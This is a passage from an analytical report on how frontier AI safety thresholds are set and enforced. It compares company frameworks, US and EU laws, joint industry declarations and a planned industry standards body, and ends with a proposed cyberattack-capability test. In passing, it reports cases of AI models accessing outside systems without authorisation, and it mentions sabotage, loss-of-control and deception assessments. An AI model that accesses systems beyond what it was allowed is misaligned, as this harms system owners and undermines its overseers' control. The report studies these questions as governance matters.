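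There is strong evidence of delay, since the committee missed its deadline and lawmakers postponed the duties partly as a result. There is much less evidence that the standards were diluted. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail in their technical requirements. In its public account, it does not say whether companies had asked for less detail or the experts had not yet worked it out. To find out, researchers would need successive drafts, the comments on them and a record of who employed the commenters, which CEN and CENELEC do not publish.

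## Frontier AI thresholds written by companies and governments

JTC 21's standards don't cover the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. Developers set the main safety thresholds for these models themselves, and a growing number of laws require them to have such thresholds. Neither the thresholds nor the laws need a consensus ballot.

A company safety framework states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers this response. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's counts. Nine frameworks had capability thresholds, nine said how often the company would run tests, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting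 development. All twelve had some way of holding the company to account. The counts don't measure how strict the frameworks are, because a promise to halt at a modest level of danger counts the same as a promise to halt at an extreme one.

### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. High requires safeguards before the company releases a model, and Critical requires them during development. Google DeepMind's wording below comes from the September 2025 version of its framework.

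| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Known biological weapons | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical training | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
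| Novel biological weapons | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Critical: helps an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | No separate threshold |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers, or AI makes progress twice as fast | High: like giving every researcher a "mid-career research engineer assistant". Critical: a new generation "in 1/5th the wall-clock time" | AI progress well above historical rates, or full automation of any Google AI research team at similar cost |

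The most obvious difference is that Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattack abilities. Its May 2025 policy acknowledged that these abilities could pose serious risks but left the threshold undecided, and the next major version left them out. Anthropic still tests for these abilities, but no test result obliges it to act.

OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would result. If tests show that a model can break into reasonably well-defended company networks by itself, it meets OpenAI's High threshold. To apply Google DeepMind's, somebody also has to estimate how many more attacks criminals would attempt with the model, how many would succeed and how much damage they would do. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and not the other's. Expected harm is closer to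 what the public cares about, but estimating it leaves more assumptions for the company to choose.

The thresholds for AI research are less precise than they look. Anthropic's test is a doubling of the rate of progress. In its example, computing power and software efficiency each triple in a normal year, which is a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means two years' worth of gains in one year, or 81-fold, not 18-fold. OpenAI's Critical threshold uses a fivefold speed-up compared with 2024, sustained for several months. If the rate of progress tripled, it could meet Anthropic's test but fall well short of OpenAI's. However, Anthropic also requires that automation plausibly explain much of the speed-up, and OpenAI has an alternative test, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", that does not depend on speed.

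### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment did not depend on what rivals did. A company that writes its own policy doesn't need anyone else to agree to it, so it can make the policy as strict as it likes.

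A company that writes its own threshold can also change it back. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps choose board members. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released a rewritten policy that separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It said of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

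Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if one pauses while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. The argument is coherent, but Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument also loses force as more companies adopt it, because if every company waits for the others, none has to act first. Anterola and colleagues note that Google DeepMind says its measures will protect society only if others provide similar protection, and that OpenAI considers other developers' behaviour when it assesses its own risk.

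Anthropic retained two conditional promises to delay. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its AI research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make a strong case that their models are safe. Neither promise applies in the more likely situation, where competitors are close behind and their safeguards are doubtful or unknown.

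Critics have not accepted the explanation. The Next Web reported that in November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and that the organisers cited the decision to drop the promise.

Smaller edits can weaken a policy too, and fewer people notice them. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard so that the standard no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later, it activated that standard for the first time. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger at that level came from large numbers of users, who were more likely to get unguarded access by getting around a model's safeguards than by stealing the model. That may well be right, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic was correcting the standard or could not meet the original version.

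The AI research threshold has moved as well. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its newest model could not fully automate entry-level AI research, but that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". The rewrite two weeks later removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one, though Anthropic still has to report on whether its models might sabotage its work, as the old threshold required. In May, Anthropic reworded the threshold for novel biological weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new text requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder for a model to meet, which would make the policy less strict.

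Between February 24 and July 8, Anthropic published the rewrite and four further versions. In that time, an international standard would have got about halfway through its default 38 weeks of ballots and consultations. Quick revision is useful when the old text is wrong. For instance, the July version clarified that the research threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, which the earlier text had left open.

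### Reaching a threshold

Anthropic told investors in a securities filing on November 10, 2026, that it had met the AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for its newest model, dated the day before, Anthropic wrote that the model itself had probably not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy lets Anthropic count a speed-up that it expects but has not yet observed.

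Outsiders can't check the forecast. In August Anthropic had put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. In Anthropic's worked example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Some of the forecasts behind the November decision remain confidential.

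Under the current policy, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and reports that outsiders review, but does not by itself require a pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. The policy lets Anthropic do this whenever it sees fit. The pause shows that a company can act cautiously after withdrawing a promise to do so, but customers and rivals cannot rely on it because Anthropic can also end it whenever it sees fit.

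OpenAI kept a firmer rule. Under its framework, if a model reaches the Critical level, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not specified them when it adopted this text in April 2025, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted at the time.

The rule had its first real test sixteen months later. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused only the activities involving Astra that did not meet new security requirements. On August 18, OpenAI added in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned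 training run was still on hold. New monitoring was using about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold and was preparing stronger safeguards for its release (*Path to Astra*).

These measures were costly. The threshold evidently prompted some of them, and a recent security breach involving OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, prompted others. But OpenAI did not halt development completely. Whether it followed its own rule depends on whether the controls it announced in August amounted to the Critical safeguards, which the framework had not specified. An internal group advises on such questions, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice. Nobody outside the company could have appealed their decision. OpenAI also said in August that it would revise the framework.

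OpenAI had already removed persuasion from its framework in the April 2025 version. The first version had included thresholds for it, with the Critical level describing content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that a developer with other protections must still measure the danger.

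### What the laws fix

In the United States, California's SB 53 was the first state law to require large developers to publish a framework, and New York's RAISE Act followed. The EU covers frontier models through the AI Act and a code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
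| Annual revenue for the main duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No minimum |
| Harm that counts as catastrophic | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | No figure |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
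| Who sets the capability thresholds | The company | The company | The company |

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits could reveal whether a company follows its framework, but they don't make a weak framework stricter.

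The numbers in these laws determine which companies and incidents the laws cover, but none of them limits a model's capabilities. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets the developer choose them.

OpenAI's case shows how little the legal figure for harm can affect those choices. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberattack that cost $20 billion would fall short of that, though it would be twenty times California's figure. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the new laws, and this document uses the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. Yet its upper tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which set the capabilities that trigger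 a response, repeat the *Preparedness Framework*'s High and Critical thresholds almost word for word.

SB 53 gives frameworks some legal force because a large developer must comply with the one it publishes, so it matters which document a company chooses. OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California law. It bars the release of a model whose remaining risk is too high, but its sections on risk tiers and safeguards don't repeat the rule to halt development at the Critical level. Anthropic also says it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The strictest promises may therefore be harder for California to enforce, although SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

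A company can also change the document it has to follow. Under SB 53, it must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days of a material change. That rule would have made Anthropic explain its February rewrite, which it did anyway, but would not have stopped it from withdrawing its promise.

### How experts wrote the EU code

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can contest this, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. Providers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, but the Act does not set out how. Until harmonised standards exist, the code of practice describes how to do this. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, but every provider still has to comply with the Act.

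The Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts, many of them academics, to chair the working groups and write the code. Nearly a thousand participants could comment, and model developers also attended separate workshops with the chairs. The experts decided which suggestions to accept, and there was no ballot at any stage. Work began in September 2024, and the final code was published on July 10, 2025, about two months late. JTC 21 took more than three years to produce its first standard, but its technical standards need to be more detailed than the code.

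Experts can still give in to pressure, or change their minds for good reasons, and it is hard to tell from the drafts which happened. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among six types of systemic risk that developers would have to address. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks for them to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested that protections for fundamental rights and democracy were becoming voluntary. The final code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but discrimination is not on the compulsory list.

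A reasonable argument for the change is that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, whereas a small, old model can also discriminate. The Act's rules for high-risk systems also already cover uses such as hiring. But the EU has since postponed those rules until December 2027, so people who relied on them have neither protection for now.

Harmful manipulation stayed on the list, so the code required OpenAI to include it in its compliance document, thirteen months after the company had removed persuasion from its own framework. But the experts did not set a threshold for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach as "exploratory" and sets no capability tiers for this risk, though it sets them for the other three risks.

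### The case against numbers in law

Numbers in laws go out of date. A limit on computing power rests on the assumption that more computing power means more danger, but developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, well under the American threshold, and about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years, under the European threshold too. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning can bring new capabilities without as much training as before. A fixed threshold can also become too strict, as cheaper computing brings more ordinary models above it.

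Lawmakers have partly planned for this. The Commission can amend the European figure without a new law, and a California agency must recommend annual updates to the definitions in SB 53, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them. American workplace limits for chemicals are harder to update.

Companies can lobby legislators as well as committees. New York's legislature passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and a ban on deploying any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies opposed it, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December. The changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million and removed the ban, but they also lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as catastrophic from 100 to 50, which made that definition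 stricter. A legislature needs only a simple majority to pass a bill, but the governor's veto power gave opponents another chance to weaken this one, much as a blocking minority does on a committee.

Officials may also lack the information to set good limits, because developers run most of the tests and decide what to publish. METR thought the public version of Anthropic's August report understated how much AI progress had accelerated, but it could make that judgment only because Anthropic had shown it the full text. A regulator working from the public version might have set a capability limit in the wrong place. This is a good reason to give regulators access to companies' data before asking them to set limits, and a weaker reason to let the companies set the limits themselves, since they have products to sell.

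In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation with compulsory audits, outside evaluators who work inside companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A binding speed limit would solve the problem Anthropic gave for withdrawing its promise to pause, because rivals would have to slow down too. But the limit would need a numerical threshold, and Anthropic has found its own measure of AI progress difficult to define.

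### Companies, laws and committees compared

The strictest rule in these documents is OpenAI's instruction to halt development, which the company wrote voluntarily. But Cheit's aircraft committee also found it easy to demand many extinguishers when nobody expected to have to install them. OpenAI set its Critical threshold when, by its own account, none of its models was yet capable enough to pose severe risks. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause as its models were approaching the next threshold. A strict rule from a single author is therefore better evidence of what that author intended when writing it than of what it will do later.

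A consensus committee would be slower to write such a rule but also slower to remove it, because a high vote requirement protects existing rules. A company's own rule lacks this protection unless the company's board resists the change. Laws fall in between because a legislature can repeal one by simple majority, but only after a public process, and companies have to comply in the meantime.

The laws are most precise about dates, fines and computing power, which officials can check without judging a model. Company frameworks are more specific about dangerous abilities, but they have become vaguer about safeguards. Anthropic's early policies listed the controls that each level required. It later found such lists "overly rigid" and now asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, though it concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. API defended its "should"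 clauses on similar grounds. A developer, like a refinery, could choose its own methods and still commit to a result that someone else can verify.

The laws add most through enforcement. Before SB 53, a developer that broke its own framework risked embarrassment, resignations and perhaps a lawsuit from investors. California can now fine it, though $1 million is little to a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be at least $15 million for such a company and far more for the largest. But a fine for breaking a framework can enforce only what the framework requires, just as making RP 75 compulsory offshore did not make it stricter.

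## What AI companies have agreed to jointly

A joint declaration, unlike a company's own policy, needs near-unanimous support because any company can refuse to sign. The voting model therefore predicts that the most reluctant signer will determine how strict it is. AI developers have signed three texts that bear on this prediction: the Seoul commitments of May 2024, the White House accord of September 2026 and the Paris Call of November 2026.

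The texts are an imperfect test of consensus voting, because nobody voted on them and governments were involved in all three. Signers also keep their own policies, so a company with strict rules gives up nothing by signing a mild text. A declaration therefore indicates what its least willing signer would accept and is poor evidence of what the others do.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord has one page of text and one of signatures, and it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", and House Speaker Mike Johnson called it "a statement of principles",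 according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

The accord describes four layers of controls and audits, followed by a promise to meet. The table lists each clause next to something at least one signer already had.

| Clause | What it leaves open | What signers already had |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Which abilities are too dangerous, and what happens if a model has them | OpenAI's rule to halt development at its Critical level until it has specified safeguards |
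| An internal team that checks the controls | How often it checks, and whom it can overrule | Anthropic's officer responsible for its policy |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Who qualifies, what they can see and whether they publish | Anthropic's outside review of reports once it meets its AI research threshold |
| An independent committee of the board | Whether it can stop a release | OpenAI's board safety committee, which can delay a release |
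| Regular meetings to set standards | How often, and how many companies must agree | The Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023 |

None of the five clauses contains a number, a defined capability, a deadline or a penalty. The accord also has no condition for halting development, although most of the company frameworks that METR compared have one. All six signers already had their own frameworks, and some were much more specific. For example, xAI's August 2025 framework allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on subjects such as biological weapons.

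The accord's wording is also weak. Connor Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the US committee that screens foreign investment. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he points out that the signers "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and that "will" appears only in the promise to meet. The accord is slightly stronger than this suggests. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes a passage in which the companies are "committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it. But a company could claim to have kept that commitment with almost any internal checks, outside evaluator and board committee.

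Under the accord's firmest clause, companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, with no exception for minor cases. Anthropic had already reported four cases of its models accessing outside systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents during testing, so half of the signers had recently fallen short of this standard. The accord sets no consequences for further incidents. Trump said that if something went wrong, "their companies are at stake", which leaves punishment to customers, investors and the courts.

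California's SB 53 already requires companies to publish frameworks and report incidents, which the accord does not. The accord goes further on outside checks, at least until Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028.

### Why the accord asks for so little

The accord that all six companies signed on September 29 does not commit them to slowing AI development, although the leaders of four of them had publicly supported a slowdown. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for one on September 12. OpenAI's Sam Altman, xAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the warnings behind it irresponsible.

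Four votes out of six would meet ANSI's example threshold of two-thirds but fail ISO's test, because two noes are more than a quarter of the votes. The accord therefore looks like what the model predicts when everyone has a veto. But Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and the text needed his signature too, so his objections could explain the omission just as well as Nvidia's or Meta's. It is also easier to support a slowdown in public than to sign a clause that sets how much to slow down and when.

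The signers disagreed about what they had achieved. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) described the accord as deliberately light-touch and reported that Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### The Seoul commitments and the Paris Call

An earlier declaration had more signers and firmer wording. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries, including China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

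All six companies behind the White House accord signed these commitments, although Nvidia joined only after the summit. In the model, adding members to a group that decides unanimously can never raise the strictest standard it can agree on, so the larger group should not have been able to go further than those six could. The Seoul signers did so because their text let each company choose its own thresholds. A cautious company could set a low threshold and a reluctant company a high one, and both could sign the same strict sentence. Promising to stop was also easier in 2024 because the danger seemed more distant, much as OpenAI's Critical level did when the company first wrote it.

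The Seoul commitments set no penalty for breaking them. Twenty companies eventually signed, but METR counted only twelve with published frameworks in 2025. xAI met the February 2025 deadline with a draft and did not publish a final version until August. Anthropic also signed, but in February 2026 it withdrew its own unconditional promise to pause. Whether that broke the Seoul commitments is debatable, since Anthropic still has thresholds and safeguards, and the signers did not appoint anyone to decide.

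The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9, 2026. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, which the White House accord lacks. But the Call has no deadlines or common risk limits, and "where appropriate" lets companies skip testing they consider inappropriate.

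Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, but the remaining companies still did not adopt a shared limit. This suggests that Google and Meta were not the main obstacle, though the evidence is weak because the governments that signed had their own interests to protect. A simpler explanation is that developers still define and measure dangerous abilities differently, so they have no common scale for setting a limit.

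### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Developers could try to build such a scale through a permanent organisation, like the one Hassabis proposed on July 14, 2026. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as an American body that AI companies would fund and that could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous. Hassabis modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokers.

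The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes how companies would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of offering a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

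That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Huang had publicly opposed the plan, and that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. Opposition from two companies had helped to block a federal body without a formal vote, and the other three went ahead without them.

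Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before Amodei's September appeal, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. By September 24 they had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

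The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and decide who is qualified to audit a developer. It would also turn the companies' existing promises into specific practices, which could supply some of the details missing from the Seoul and White House texts. The founders had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of that work, but some members of the working group doubted that it had enough resources.

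Membership was also undecided. 李 reported that the founders did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open-source models in the first round of assessments, but could add them later if they produced a sufficiently capable model. The Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報, *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*) reported that the authority would decide which models count as frontier models and that its standards would be voluntary.

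The September reports described neither a voting rule nor any enforcement powers. If the three founders each had one vote, a simple majority and a two-thirds majority would both require two votes. The more important choice is whether one company can block a standard alone, as it could under unanimity or ISO's one-quarter test. With six members, a standard would need four votes under either a simple or two-thirds majority, five under ISO's test and six under unanimity.

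### How a public regulator approves FINRA's rules

FINRA is private, but the Securities Exchange Act puts it under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join. FINRA's board adopts most rules without a vote by member firms. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that public representatives must outnumber industry representatives on the board.

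FINRA then files the proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC normally has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or begin proceedings to decide. It can approve the rule only if it is consistent with the Act, which requires rules to protect investors and the public interest without unnecessarily burdening competition. Some changes, such as new fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

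The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them through its own rulemaking. FERC has no such power over NERC's electricity standards, though NERC's board can act when a ballot fails.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow its rules | Nearly all firms that trade securities for the public | Nobody, because the standards are voluntary |
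| Who approves the rules | The SEC, after public comment | No government body |
| Who controls the board | A majority of public representatives | Not announced |
| What happens to rule-breakers | Fines, suspension or expulsion, with appeal to the SEC | Not announced |

If the founders adopted a safety test that all their current models pass easily, a regulator with the SEC's powers could reject the test as too weak or write a harder one. Without a regulator, the founders' test would stand. Outsiders would also lose the right to comment before a rule takes effect, and a company that the authority treated unfairly would have no public body to appeal to.

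Federal supervision has also helped protect FINRA and the stock exchanges from some antitrust lawsuits. AI companies that set common rules without that supervision would be more exposed to these lawsuits, particularly if they agreed to delay products. Amodei had asked the government to waive antitrust restrictions so that developers could cooperate on safety. The Council on Foreign Relations thought Trump's signature on the accord might signal tolerance of such cooperation, but a later president could take a different position.

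Approval by a regulator does not guarantee strict rules, because the officials who review them may defer to industry or share the president's view that the warnings are exaggerated. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the authority independent of the president, but the authority would be judging the same companies that founded it.

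### Speed, money and exclusion

Supporters of an industry body expect it to work quickly. The companies hoped to go from a public proposal to a working organisation in about six months, whereas JTC 21 took more than three years to produce its first European standard. Founding an organisation is much easier than writing a standard, so this comparison overstates the companies' advantage in speed. Still, three developers with similar models have less to settle than 34 national delegations.

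AI companies also have the staff and computers that testing requires. Hassabis wrote that funding would probably have to come mostly from industry to attract "world-class technical talent" and pay for large-scale testing. The Council on Foreign Relations agrees that people who can test frontier models properly are scarce and increasingly work for private companies. But it compares an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis after taking fees from the issuers whose debt they rated. It proposes letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the process that defines "safe."

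The authority's choice of leaders might reduce this risk. The scientific advisers under consideration included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the federal testing centre but also sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. However, the working group had not yet contacted some of the candidates, and an adviser without a vote could do little about a weak standard.

The best argument for the plan is that it would set a common minimum standard. Such a standard could remove Anthropic's reason for withdrawing its promise to pause, if it covered the company's rivals. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the White House accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but thought important questions remained. Leaving out Meta weakens the argument for a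 common standard. A smaller group can agree on a stricter rule, but a stricter rule also gives each company outside the group more to gain by ignoring it.

Smaller developers have the opposite worry, that they will have to follow rules they didn't agree to. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting the largest companies write them. Rules shaped by large companies to suit themselves can still be strict for small ones. An expensive audit could cost Google a tiny share of its revenue but keep a small rival out of the market, even if it did nothing to make Google's models safer.

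Enforcement is the other main objection. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, also rejects relying on the companies alone. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating new institutions without solving the underlying problem.

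A voluntary authority could still have some influence without legal powers. Woodstove makers sought UL's label because insurers and building codes asked for it, and large customers could insist on models that an approved auditor had checked. States could also write the authority's standards into law, as federal regulators did with API's standards. Developers would then have to comply, but the companies that wrote the standards would have decided how strict they were.

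## Would frontier AI thresholds survive a consensus ballot?

Before a committee could vote on a common capability threshold, someone would have to write one that means the same thing for every developer. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to do this for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. They looked for a common floor, meaning a minimum threshold that triggers extra safeguards and a shared way to measure whether a model has reached it. A company could still set a stricter threshold.

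### A floor for cyberattacks

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply three numbers:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

The harm that AI adds is the total harm from every kind of attack with AI, minus the total without it. For example, criminals are assumed to make 80 million phishing attempts a year to take over accounts. A model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview might add 20% more attempts. If 12% of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion a year. Adding nine other kinds of attack brings the total to $67.9 billion if anyone can use the model online, but this figure depends heavily on who has access.

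| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, online | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, online, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | Under $0.01 billion |

These figures are very rough. They assume that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year without AI, but the true cost could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues had no measurements of how well filters and vetting work, so they chose the values themselves. They also left out the ways AI helps defenders.

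The total also depends little on how good a model is at advanced hacking, because about 73% of it comes from low-skill crime such as phishing. By the same method, a model that can't take over a company's network would still add $49.9 billion. Much weaker models would therefore also exceed a limit of $1 billion a year, which the study takes from California's definition of a catastrophic incident.

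Anterola and colleagues define the floor with a test instead of a dollar figure. The model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). It reaches the floor when it completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts in early 2026. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two out of ten and Mythos Preview in six, so the common floor would have applied to both. OpenAI added safeguards because GPT-5.5 had reached its High threshold. Mythos Preview did better on the test, but Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so it did not require a response.

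The rule still needs work because a single success is always enough to satisfy it, however many other attempts fail. Anterola and colleagues tried to stop one lucky run from deciding the result by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the type of interval they chose, one success is enough to put it there. A model with a 5% chance of completing the attack would reach the floor 40% of the time if it had ten attempts, and 92% of the time if it had fifty. A committee would have to set the number of attempts, and developers would have a reason to want fewer.

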